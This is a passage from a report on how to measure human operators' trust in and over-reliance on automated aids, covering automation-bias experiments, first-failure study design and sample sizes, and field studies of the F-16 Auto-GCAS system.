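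These correlations are not comparable with Patton's. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all the decisions made at each level of trust and correlated the averages with trust, which removes most of the variation between one decision and the next. Suppose the chance of switching rises in a straight line from 30 per cent at a trust score of 0 to 70 per cent at 10, with every score equally common. The averages would correlate perfectly with trust, but individual decisions would have a correlation of only about 0.25. The participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which a drone analyst rarely does so promptly, and rated their trust just before the next one.

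Asking people about reliance rather than trust may help. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's advice, which still leaves 82 per cent of the variation in following advice unexplained.

So questionnaires are a poor way to find out which analysts have stopped checking. They are more defensible as a measure of a whole unit. In the studies Patton reviewed, trust and use both rose and fell with the automation's reliability. A drop in a unit's average score could therefore be an early sign that the aid has got worse, and the nine questions take a few minutes to answer.

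### Inferring trust from a log

A log entry can show that an analyst accepted a cue after two seconds, but not why. She may have recognised the vehicle instantly, stopped checking cues, or been told to clear the queue by noon. Other entries can help distinguish these explanations. If she also rejects wrong cues after two seconds, she is probably an expert. If she slows down when the queue is short, time pressure is the more likely explanation.

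Patton complains that many researchers skip this work and treat use of the automation as a measure of trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tested five ways of estimating people's trust from the history of their sessions, such as the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. On sessions held back for testing, the estimates correlated with stated trust at between 0.25 and 0.51, and none was good at identifying the moments when trust was very high or very low. More detailed logs might improve the estimates. Their weakness matters less to a commander than to a psychologist, because a commander needs to know whether his analysts catch wrong cues, and he can measure that without knowing how they feel about the aid. Somebody will have to ask the analysts when he needs to know why they miss wrong cues, for instance to choose between retraining them and hiring more.

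## Laboratory experiments on the first failure

An analyst in the hypothetical drone unit gets a wrong cue about once a month, so researchers might wait weeks to see how she handles one. In a laboratory, they can create one in an afternoon. They give a participant an aid that is right every time until they make it fail once, then record whether the participant notices.

### Early and late in half an hour

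Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996) describes an early experiment of this kind. Some participants used a flight simulator in which they did a tracking task, managed fuel and monitored the engines at the same time. The automation failed once in 30 minutes. More people noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten.

Tiredness or boredom, rather than growing trust in the automation, may explain the decline, because a separate group who did only a simple visual watch-keeping task showed it too. People who monitored the engines and had no other flight tasks did equally well early and late. Competing work therefore seems to be part of the problem, as it could be for an analyst with forty clips waiting.

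Tiredness and losing the habit of checking would look the same in a half-hour session but very different over months, because a tired analyst recovers overnight, whereas one who has lost the habit probably doesn't. If analysts miss more wrong cues at the end of a shift, a commander can shorten the shifts, but that won't help much if their checking has been declining for months.

### Five correct diagnoses or twenty

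In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed. They had 88 engineering students look after a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. Whenever a fault occurred, the aid diagnosed it and offered to repair it. A student could accept the diagnosis at once or click through the gauges to verify it.

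Half the students worked for 30 minutes, during which the aid diagnosed five faults correctly. The other half worked for two hours and saw 20 correct diagnoses. Then the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis. In each half, 22 students had never seen the aid make a mistake before then, while the other 22 had seen one at the start of the session. The table shows how many followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

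| Correct diagnoses beforehand | Aid's first failure | Aid's second failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, nine of the 44 students encountering the aid's first failure followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 encountering its second, a statistically significant difference. The number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect. Among students encountering a first failure, 27 per cent followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and 14 per cent after 20, which is the opposite direction from what a theory of growing complacency would predict.

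This is weak evidence that a longer run of success does no harm. With 22 people in each group, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the share misled runs from a 37-point fall to a 10-point rise, so the result is consistent with a real increase of several points.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, that the students practised for about four hours and had to pass a skills test. The experimenters told them that the aid was not perfect and that they should always cross-check it. A fifth of those who had not seen it fail still followed its first wrong diagnosis. In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, the figure ranged from 20 to 75 per cent, which is too wide a range to justify applying a single "miss rate" from this literature to a drone unit.

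Students who saw the aid fail at the start trusted it less, and their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking did not fall back as their trust recovered. Over the two hours they opened 97 per cent of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92 per cent among students who had seen no failure. A researcher relying only on a trust questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the effect of the early failure was fading.

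### Looking without seeing

Of the 11 students the aid misled, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened all of them, and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis.

The experimenters stopped the simulation at that moment and asked the five students what they had seen. Four could not report it correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, when it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not give a clear reason.

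Manzey and colleagues had seen signs of the same thing in an earlier experiment with 56 students, some of whom worked without an aid. Eighteen people followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened all the necessary readings. Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who were misled would have appeared in a log to have checked properly.

An analyst's checking rate could therefore stay high while her checks stopped catching errors.

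Recording how long each check takes would help a little. In the first experiment, the students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer than usual on each reading, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who missed it spent their usual time. But the two groups had spent about the same time on each reading while the aid was still right, so a supervisor could not have used the timing of routine checks to predict who would miss the error.

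### Wrong advice, missing advice and expected trouble

An aid can fail by giving bad advice or by giving none. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) compared these failures in a simulated process-control task. After several trials with a perfect aid, one group received a wrong diagnosis and another lost the aid. A control group worked without an aid throughout. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People who lost the aid mostly coped, though they took longer and became somewhat less accurate.

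For the drone unit, this suggests that a fuel lorry marked as a launcher is more dangerous than a launcher left unmarked. But the unit has reason to be wary of that inference, because people in the experiment could presumably tell that the advice they were used to hadn't arrived. An analyst can't tell when the aid has missed a launcher, because the clip looks just like one with nothing in it.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), which used simulated air traffic control, concludes that having a simpler aid alongside a more capable one could help when the capable one fails, if the simpler one keeps working. If both fail, having two could make matters worse. Two detectors trained on the same daytime footage would probably fail together under trees.

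Expectations matter as well as experience. In a 2021 experiment, also on simulated air traffic control, Bowden and colleagues told participants how reliable the automation would be, and it then missed a single conflict between aircraft. People caught the miss more often if it came when they had been told to expect lower reliability. The general warning given to Manzey's students did not protect a fifth of the newcomers, so a warning about when to expect trouble may be more useful. An analyst already knows that no aid is perfect, but she can act on advice to check more carefully in thermal imagery.

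### The truck on the runway

*Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment* reports a NASA experiment on whether people notice unexpected objects, which is easy to mistake for another test of a first failure. Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues had 60 non-pilots perform the last five minutes of a simulated landing twice. About ten seconds before touchdown on the first run, a truck drove onto the runway. On the second run, a small plane flew into the airspace above the runway. Afterwards the researchers asked the participants whether they had seen anything on or above the runway.

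The experiment had three groups of 20 people, and the automation did a different amount of the flying for each group. On the first run, 42 of the 60 people missed the truck, and on the second, 30 missed the plane. The results varied with how much of the flying the automation did.

| Who flew the aircraft | Missed the truck | Missed the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Automation controlled path and speed | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
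| Person steered, automation controlled speed | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Person controlled both | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The automation never failed, since it flew the approach correctly, gave no bad advice and was not supposed to detect trucks. The experiment measured *inattentional blindness*, a failure to notice something visible but unexpected while attending to something else. Three-quarters of the people flying entirely by hand, with no automation to rely on, also missed the truck.

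In the second run, the group with full automation improved most, and their ratings of mental demand and effort went up. Kennedy and colleagues think that these participants had attention to spare and started using it, whereas people flying by hand had none left. That fits with Manzey's finding that one bad experience makes people more careful. But the experience may not fully explain the improvement, because the questions after the first run told everyone that there had been something to see, and a plane may be easier to spot than a truck. Despite those questions, 27 people missed the plane as well as the truck.

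### One critical trial per person

Most of these experiments get one critical observation from each participant. The NASA study got two, but by the second run the participants knew about the staged failure. Researchers therefore have to compare people who meet the failure early with different people who meet it late, and they need many participants to get precise results.

Comparing groups is a legitimate way to estimate an average effect, since people are assigned to them at random, but it is much less informative about individuals. Suppose 20 per cent of people miss a failure in the first week and 40 per cent of a different group miss it in the sixth month. Everyone may have become a little less careful, or most people may not have changed while a fifth have stopped checking altogether. A commander would respond to the first situation with new procedures for the whole unit, and to the second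 by talking to a few analysts.

Laboratory exposure is also very short. Manzey's students had at most two hours with the aid, and the landing lasted five minutes. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes another experiment, in which people practised with perfect automation for several hours before it failed. That is a long time for this field, but an analyst in the drone unit exceeds it on her first day.

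### Whether experts behave the same way

Most participants so far have been students or other volunteers with no career at stake. Researchers have argued since at least 2018 about whether the results apply to professionals, although much of the argument concerns a narrower claim called the *lumberjack effect*. This claim, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that the more of a task automation takes over, the more it helps while it works and the more it hurts when it fails.

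In an experiment that Wickens describes, people moved a simulated robot arm either by following a guidance line on the screen or by letting an autopilot follow it. On the seventh trial, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. People with the autopilot had performed better than the others until then, but they did worse on that trial.

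Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the claim that more automation makes operators worse at handling failures. Crews of licensed nuclear operators carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale control-room simulator with different amounts of automation. More automation did not measurably worsen their handling of failures, and their awareness of the situation appeared to improve. In an earlier paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, the two researchers had questioned whether the existing data were suitable for designing complex workplaces.

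Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied with five criticisms in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most damaging here is that the aid never failed. It was a computerised system that helped the crews through their procedures, and the failure was in a plant valve. A working aid that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a stuck valve.

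They also objected to measuring awareness by asking operators which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance during failures. The operators' own ratings, which Jamieson and Skraaning gave little weight, suggested that more automation left them further out of the loop. With eight crews, the study might have been too small to detect a real effect.

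In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answer each criticism and keep their sceptical conclusion. The lumberjack effect rests on a meta-analysis of 18 studies, and their opponents, Wickens and colleagues, concede that this analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces.

The argument resumed in 2024 in a series of commentaries on the same two sceptics' new classification of automation failures. One critic pointed out that every crew faced a stuck valve in all four of its scenarios, so the fault could hardly have surprised them after the first. The sceptics answered that the remedy was far from obvious and that some crews never found it. They also cited a reanalysis that added two scenarios, had much greater statistical power and again found no effect of automation on performance.

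That reanalysis partly addresses the complaint about size, but not the one about surprise, because a crew can find a fault difficult to fix without finding it unexpected. If only a crew's first scenario counts as a first encounter, eight crews spread over four levels of automation provide about two first encounters per level. That is too few to learn much about first failures, whatever the results were.

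The sceptics' broader complaint, which several of the commentators shared, is fair. Laboratory aids usually fail at random, so people have no chance to learn when to be careful. In the field, failures tend to have causes that an experienced operator can learn to recognise, such as bad weather or an unusual sensor angle. An analyst who learns that the aid performs poorly under tree cover is developing calibrated reliance, which an experiment with random failures would never show. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) suggests that classifying failures by type could also help testers identify hazards in operational systems.

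Whether more automation makes failures worse for experts is unsettled, but there is better evidence that experts are vulnerable to failures at all. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found complacency among both experts and novices, and found that simple practice did not overcome it. Wickens reports on 48 people with experience of air traffic control who used an aid for resolving conflicts that worked perfectly until it directed one aircraft into the path of another. Despite their experience, their performance dropped at that first failure. The drop was much smaller among those who had an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes, which they needed to see what was wrong with the advice.

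### From hours to months

The experiments agree most clearly that people who have never seen an aid fail are more likely to follow it into an error than people who have. They agree much less about the effect of time. Detection fell within half an hour in Molloy and Parasuraman's experiment, while the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment did no worse after two hours than after 30 minutes. Manzey and colleagues warn that such effects usually develop over months and years, and that it is hard to tell how compressing them into a couple of hours changes their strength.

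The gap is also large when counted in cues. Manzey's longest run without a failure was 20 correct diagnoses. The drone analyst sees 20 cues in a morning and, on average, about 1,000 between one wrong cue and the next. The laboratory results don't show whether her checking would level off after the first week or keep falling for a year.

It is also unknown how long a failure makes operators more careful. In Manzey's experiment, the effect lasted for the full two hours of observation. Suppose a wrong cue makes an analyst more careful for five working days. With random errors at a rate of one in 1,000, she would be more careful only about 22 per cent of the time. If the effect lasted 60 working days, the figure would be 95 per cent, and occasional natural errors would be enough to keep her alert.

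Both figures apply only if the analyst finds out about each error. This was easy in the laboratory. In Manzey's simulation, for example, the warning light stayed red after a student ordered the wrong repair. But an analyst who forwards a fuel lorry as a launcher may not hear about it for nine days, or ever. If she never finds out, she learns nothing from the error and takes it for another correct cue.

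## How many operators a once-only event requires

Each operator can give researchers only one result on first failures, caught or missed, so getting more results means recruiting more people. The drone unit's 60 operators are enough to estimate roughly what share of people miss a first failure, but far too few to show whether that share changes with experience.

### Why a second failure does not help

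Researchers usually repeat a noisy measurement, but an operator's first unexpected event changes how they respond to later ones. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 simulator studies in which pilots met unexpected events. Pilots missed 48 per cent of first events and 29 per cent of later ones, so an average over a pilot's first and second events would describe neither.

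The drop came entirely from events outside the cockpit window, where the miss rate fell from 50 to 23 per cent. For events on the instrument panel, it was 41 per cent both times. Hooey and colleagues suggest that pilots already expect trouble on the panel from real flying, so the first such event didn't really surprise them. If the same holds for analysts, a wrong cue in thermal imagery, where they expect mistakes, may give a more repeatable measurement than one on an open road at noon.

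One result per operator also can't separate individual differences from chance. If 30 of the 60 operators miss their first failure, all 60 may have had a 50 per cent chance of missing it, or 30 may have been certain to miss it and the other 30 certain to catch it. Two independent trials per person would separate these cases, because about 15 people would miss both failures in the first case and 30 in the second. But a second trial can't repeat the first, because by then the operator has already seen the aid fail.

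Kreitz, Schnuerch and colleagues (2015) faced this problem when studying inattentional blindness in *Some See It, Some Don't*. To find out whether some people are more prone than others to missing unexpected objects, they tested whether personality predicted who missed a grey square. Of the 3,206 people who started the online study, 1,104 finished, and 554 remained after exclusions for reasons such as having guessed its purpose. People who scored low on openness to experience were more likely to miss the square. A commander couldn't use a tendency like this, found across hundreds of people, to decide which analyst to retrain.

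Even a miss can be hard to interpret. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) gave some 25,000 people one critical trial each and analysed the answers as if they came from a single "super subject". They avoided conclusions about individuals partly because anyone can blink at the wrong moment or press the wrong button. They also asked people who had been shown nothing unusual whether they had noticed anything, and in one experiment 7 per cent said yes. A study of analysts needs the same control, because an analyst who rejects 5 per cent of correct cues more or less at random will also reject a wrong cue 5 per cent of the time without having noticed an error.

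### What 60 results can show

If all 60 operators meet a first failure and half of them miss it, the usual 95 per cent interval for the true miss rate is

0.5 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 60) = 0.5 ± 0.127,

or roughly 37 to 63 per cent. Halving that width would take 240 operators. Many studies have far fewer than 60. According to Wickens, Sebok and colleagues, in *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen*, even a well-designed flight simulation may involve only eight to ten pilots, too few to show how pilots respond to abnormal events. If five of ten pilots miss an event, the exact interval runs from 19 to 81 per cent.

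If testers stage a first failure for 30 operators and every one of them catches it, the true miss rate could still be nearly one in ten. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance that all 30 catch the failure is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is 9.5 per cent. A shortcut called the *rule of three* puts the upper 95 per cent limit on an event's rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without the event. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. Testers would need 300 operators and no misses to bring the limit down to 1 per cent.

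The upper limit is a poor input for further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such limits compounds their pessimism. If an aid makes no errors in 3,000 cues, the upper limit on its error rate is 0.1 per cent. Multiplying that by a 10 per cent upper limit on the share of errors that operators miss gives one missed error in 10,000 cues, which is more pessimistic than a true 95 per cent limit on the rate of missed errors.

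*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) recommends using outside information instead. Testers might decide to count earlier experiments as equivalent to ten operators, four of whom missed the failure. Adding 30 operators with no misses gives an estimate of 4 in 40, or 10 per cent. If they count the experiments as 100 operators, 40 of whom missed it, the estimate becomes 40 in 130, or 31 per cent. Laboratory miss rates vary so much that either choice would be hard to defend, so testers who use this method should publish the estimates from several choices.

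### Comparing early failures with late ones

A commander will mostly want to know whether operators miss more first failures after months of use than in the first week. This requires two groups of operators. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

*n* per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

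Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent when there is no difference. The 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance, called its *power*, of detecting a difference of the assumed size.

For miss rates of 30 and 50 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04, or 91 operators per group after rounding up. A common variant, which pools the two groups when calculating the false-alarm risk, gives 93. The table in *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, from the British research unit MRC CBU, gives 95. The differences are trivial, and the calculations below use 93. Detecting a smaller change takes many more operators. For miss rates of 30 and 40 per cent, the same table gives 358 per group.

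Detecting a difference also takes fewer operators than measuring its size precisely. If 93 operators per group produced miss rates of exactly 30 and 50 per cent, the interval for the difference would run from about 6 to 34 points. The commander would know that the miss rate had risen, but not whether the rise was slight or alarming. Naqvi and colleagues therefore recommend planning the sample around a target interval width when the size of an effect matters. Estimating this difference to within 10 points either way would take 177 operators per group.

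These figures treat the operators as independent of one another, but analysts in the same crew share a supervisor and pick up each other's habits. Statisticians measure the resemblance with a within-crew correlation, which is 0 if crewmates are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they always get the same result. When a study assigns whole crews to the early or the late group, it has to multiply the number of operators by the *design effect*:

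1 + (crew size − 1) × correlation = 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4

With crews of five and a correlation of 0.1, the requirement rises from 93 to about 130 operators per group, or 26 crews. The two groups together need 260 people, more than four times the size of the drone unit. The 0.1 is a guess, taken from the top of the range common in medical studies. Analysts who talk all day could resemble each other more, and a correlation of 0.3 would raise the requirement to about 205 per group.

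Splitting each crew between the two groups would cancel out the differences between crews, but the first analyst to catch the error will probably tell the colleague at the next desk, who then knows that the aid can fail. Medical researchers also worry about participants influencing each other, which is the main reason they randomise whole clusters, according to Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011) in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*.

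Hemming and colleagues also give a quick test of whether a study is feasible. The number of clusters per group must exceed the sample size for independent people multiplied by the correlation. The drone unit would therefore need more than 93 × 0.1 = 9.3 crews per group, but it has six. The unit has about a 27 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent, and even infinitely large crews would raise that chance only to about 62 per cent. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* describes a similar case, in which 1,400 people in 14 clusters with a correlation of 0.1 still leave an uncertainty of 10 points either way. A force planning such a study should recruit more crews, even small ones.

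### Waiting for natural failures

Testers could wait for the aid to make errors instead of staging them. If the aid gives 50 cues a day and errors occur at random in one cue in 1,000, the chance that an operator has encountered at least one error after *d* working days is 1 − 0.999^(50*d*).

| Working days | Share who have met an error | Operators out of 60 who have not |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 47 |
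| 20 | 63% | 22 |
| 60 | 95% | 3 |
| 120 | 99.8% | fewer than 1 |

Most first failures therefore happen early, and a study that waits for late ones will find few. Only about one analyst in 400 goes six months without meeting an error, so a force would have to start with about 38,000 analysts to find 93 who do.

A more accurate aid creates the opposite problem, because it rarely fails. If it errs once in 100,000 cues, 94 per cent of operators still haven't met an error after 120 working days, but the whole unit gets only one wrong cue every 33 working days. Natural failures would therefore supply only three or four results in six months. With an aid that fails often enough to study, researchers soon run out of operators who haven't met an error.

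The table also includes errors that nobody notices. In the log, an accepted wrong cue looks like a correct one until another source exposes it, so miss rates calculated from the log tend to be too low. Suppose 60 operators each encounter a first failure, 30 catch it and 30 miss it, and other sources later expose ten of the misses. The log then shows 40 errors, ten of them misses, which gives a miss rate of 25 per cent instead of the true 50 per cent.

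Re-examining a random tenth of the accepted cues would correct the bias, but slowly. A reviewer would have to check about 300 cues a day, which would take 100 minutes at 20 seconds each. If analysts miss half of the unit's three daily errors, the reviewer would find one missed error about every seven working days.

Aviation researchers have had related trouble with real flights. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) had hoped to include accident reports in their analysis for *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, but found it very difficult to tell from flight-recorder data when a pilot had noticed something, because the aircraft lacked a simulator's video and eye-tracking equipment.

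Unnoticed errors also lengthen the waiting times. If half of all errors in the drone unit go unnoticed and nobody reports them back, only 39 per cent of operators will have knowingly seen the aid fail by the end of 20 working days, and it will take 120 days to reach 95 per cent. More operators who haven't knowingly seen a failure will therefore be left to study late on, but testers can't identify them from the log.

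### Survival analysis and people who leave

*Survival analysis* is a set of statistical methods for studying the time until an event, such as a death or a machine's breakdown. It suits first failures because it can use incomplete records. An analyst who rotates out after two months without meeting an error still contributes two months of information, even though nobody will know when her first failure would have come. Statisticians call such a record *censored*.

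The simplest version divides time into periods. In each one, the *hazard* is the number of operators who meet their first failure divided by the number who began the period without having met one and were still in the unit. An invented record of the drone unit, in which two people rotate out after month one and two more after month two, might look like this:

| Month | At risk | Met first failure | Hazard | Left afterwards without one |
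|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 38 | 63% | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 13 | 65% | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 |

The estimated chance of completing all three months without encountering an error is 0.37 × 0.35 × 0.40, or about 5 per cent, so 95 per cent of operators would have encountered one. Counting the four leavers as if they had stayed and encountered no error would give 90 per cent. The method assumes that leavers would have been as likely to encounter an error as those who stayed, which would be false if, for example, the unit rotated people out of its most error-prone missions first.

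These hazards describe how often the aid's errors reach operators. To learn how operators respond to those errors, testers have to divide each month's first failures into caught and missed. Month three has only three first failures. If two are missed, the exact interval for the miss rate runs from 9 to 99 per cent, and no statistical method will narrow it much without outside assumptions.

The late group may also differ from the early group in ways unrelated to experience. A crew that watches forest gets more errors than one that watches desert, so most early failures come from forest crews and most late ones come from desert crews. If everyone started in January, everyone with six months' experience is working in July, perhaps on a different mission and with leaves on the trees. Any of these differences could cause a rise in misses.

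Randomly assigning when the failure happens makes the people in the two groups comparable. It doesn't remove the effect of the season, since the late failures still happen in July. To remove it, crews would have to start in different months, or testers would have to use the same staged clip early and late.

Engineers who test weapons can study change over time with only one result per item. A missile or an airbag works only once, so a test shows whether it had deteriorated by that date but not when. *Robust Estimators and Test-Statistics for One-Shot Device Testing Under the Exponential Distribution* (Balakrishnan, Castilla and colleagues, 2017) uses an example with 90 such devices, 30 for each of three test times. Ten failed at the earliest time, 15 at the middle one and 23 at the latest, which makes the decline clear even though no device was tested twice.

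Testers could likewise stage first failures for different analysts in months one, three and six. But unlike a spoiled device, which stays spoiled, an analyst who would have missed an error in month three may be alert again by month six. Balakrishnan and Castilla (2020), in *Divergence-based robust inference under proportional hazards model for one-shot device life-test*, also caution that results can be very sensitive to a wrong model, because the data contain no lifetimes. Engineers often heat devices to make them fail sooner. The equivalent for analysts would be to squeeze 6,000 cues into a fortnight, but there is little reason to think this has the same effect as six months of ordinary work.

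### Partial remedies

In a simulator, testers can draw each crew's failure date at random and show every crew the same clip. The results apply to real work only if analysts behave in the simulator as they do on duty, which is doubtful if they expect a test. Casner, a researcher on *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), advises trainers to vary emergencies and sometimes take pilots by surprise, because routine drills don't prepare them for the confusion of a real emergency.

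Foyle and Hooey (2003), in *Improving Evaluation and System Design Through the Use of Off-Nominal Testing*, recommend that 80 to 90 per cent of test scenarios be normal, so that participants come to expect the system to work. They save the most disruptive event for the last trial, where it can't affect later ones, but acknowledge that one result per person often leaves too little data to compare conditions. The drone aid presents a further difficulty, because by day 60 a staged error would be the first for only about one analyst in 20, unless the others had failed to notice earlier real errors. Planting the error during live work would not solve this, and any analyst who had not yet seen an error could not be tested on a first one afterwards.

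The obvious way to reach 260 operators is to pool several units. The crude method is to add up all the results. In an example from Hooey and colleagues, one study has one miss among five pilots and another has 30 among 50, which gives a pooled rate of 31 in 55, or 56 per cent. A *hierarchical model* instead estimates a rate for each unit and how much the units vary, and it pulls the estimates for small units towards the overall average. If the two studies were units, the estimate for the one with one miss in five would fall somewhere between 20 and 56 per cent.

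Pooling data across units in a hierarchical model works if the units are similar enough for one to be informative about another. Differences in equipment can make them less comparable. Wickens and colleagues warn that pilots' 50 per cent miss rate for first events outside the cockpit window may be too high, because many of the studies used a display that drew their eyes down into the cockpit. If the drone units whose crews face late failures also have a newer interface, the model won't separate the effect of the interface from the effect of timing. The force can largely avoid this by having every unit supply crews for both early and late failures.

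Another approach is to measure something that happens more often. Wickens and colleagues propose modelling what comes before pilots' errors, such as lapses of attention and high workload, because the errors themselves are so rare. For analysts, one candidate is the near miss, such as when the aid draws a box around the wrong part of the right vehicle. If the aid made this minor error ten times as often as it misidentified a vehicle, each analyst would get one about every two working days. Using near misses as a substitute assumes that people who catch minor errors also catch serious ones.

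It also assumes that minor errors don't make people more careful about serious ones. This may depend on what people blame for the minor errors. In one of Foyle and Hooey's simulations, an aircraft that was missing from the pilots' electronic map crossed in front of them. The pilots blamed a known limitation of airport surveillance, and their trust in the map was unaffected. Analysts who blame a bad box on a shaky camera might remain just as unprepared for a real misidentification.

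The checking rate is the substitute measure that provides the most data. With 1,000 cues a month, testers can estimate one analyst's rate to within about 3 percentage points, if her decisions are roughly independent. But more than half of the people misled in Manzey and colleagues' two experiments had opened all the evidence they needed, so checking is at best a partial guide to catching errors. To measure how well checking rates predict who catches errors, a force would have to stage failures for a few hundred analysts whose rates it already knew. It could do that once, across many units, and then use the result to interpret the logs of units too small to run such a study.

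## Studies and incident reports from fielded military systems

In September 2014 the US Air Force began using a system on its F-16s that takes the controls from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Over the next few years, researchers surveyed and interviewed hundreds of the pilots who flew with it. They learned a lot about how trust in a military system changes after fielding, but much less about how the pilots' flying changed.

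### A system that takes over the aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, is for pilots who black out in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* how the system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects the flight path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 G and returns control to the pilot.

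Before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which can take control from the pilot, ground-collision systems only gave warnings. So many of these were needless that pilots turned the systems off, and a review in 2005 and 2006 found that the systems had not reduced the rate of crashes into the ground. The designers of Auto-GCAS ranked staying out of the pilot's way above preventing a collision. To find out when a takeover would feel premature, they had pilots fly towards terrain, pull up at their own comfort limit and rate their anxiety. Pilots would accept a takeover no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up could still clear the ground.

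A drone analyst relies on her aid by accepting its cues, while an F-16 pilot relies on Auto-GCAS by choosing to leave it switched on. He relies on it too much if he flies closer to the ground because he expects it to save him. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) warned early, in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, that overconfident pilots might fly more aggressively and treat a safety device as a combat tool.

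### Fifteen test pilots

The first study of trust in Auto-GCAS took place before the system was fielded. For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had worked with the system for a median of two and a half years. The researchers gave the pilots an online questionnaire, interviewed them, and observed test missions and social gatherings after work.

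According to Lyons and colleagues, these pilots cared most that the system avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because it was reliable and flew the same recovery they would have flown. They liked the chevrons, two arrows on the head-up display that move together as the aircraft approaches the point where the system takes over. Some pilots trusted the system before flying with it because they thought highly of the engineers.

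Test pilots are a poor guide to how squadron pilots will react. They knew the engineers personally and had repeatedly seen the system work. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that by the end of development testing in 2010, it had made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of three, the upper 95 per cent limit on its failure rate under test conditions was about one in 560 recoveries. Squadron pilots knew of this record only from others. Koltai and colleagues suggested observing how younger pilots used the system in real operations.

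### Three rounds with squadron pilots

*AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) announced the start of a planned four-year Air Force field study. Researchers planned to visit bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, and a large survey went out in April 2015. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises three yearly rounds with F-16 pilots.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
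|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust, as Lyons describes it | moderate at best | moderate to high | very high |
| Activation rate | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |

Pilots did not much like the idea of the system at first, according to Air University's *Performance wing team researches human machine trust*. In the first year they knew little about it, and squadrons had different policies on using it. Some flew with it off. In a survey of 142 pilots, trust was related to how well they thought the system performed, what benefits they saw in it, and how strongly they expected automation in general to be perfect.

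Auto-GCAS also had many early errors despite its clean test record, but first-year interviews suggest that these did not ruin its reputation. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, found that pilots tended to attribute faults to hardware problems, and that activations did not harm the system's reputation either. The pilots in Foyle and Hooey's simulation had excused their electronic map in much the same way. Ho and colleagues concluded that the F-16 pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS appropriately, with a healthy scepticism.

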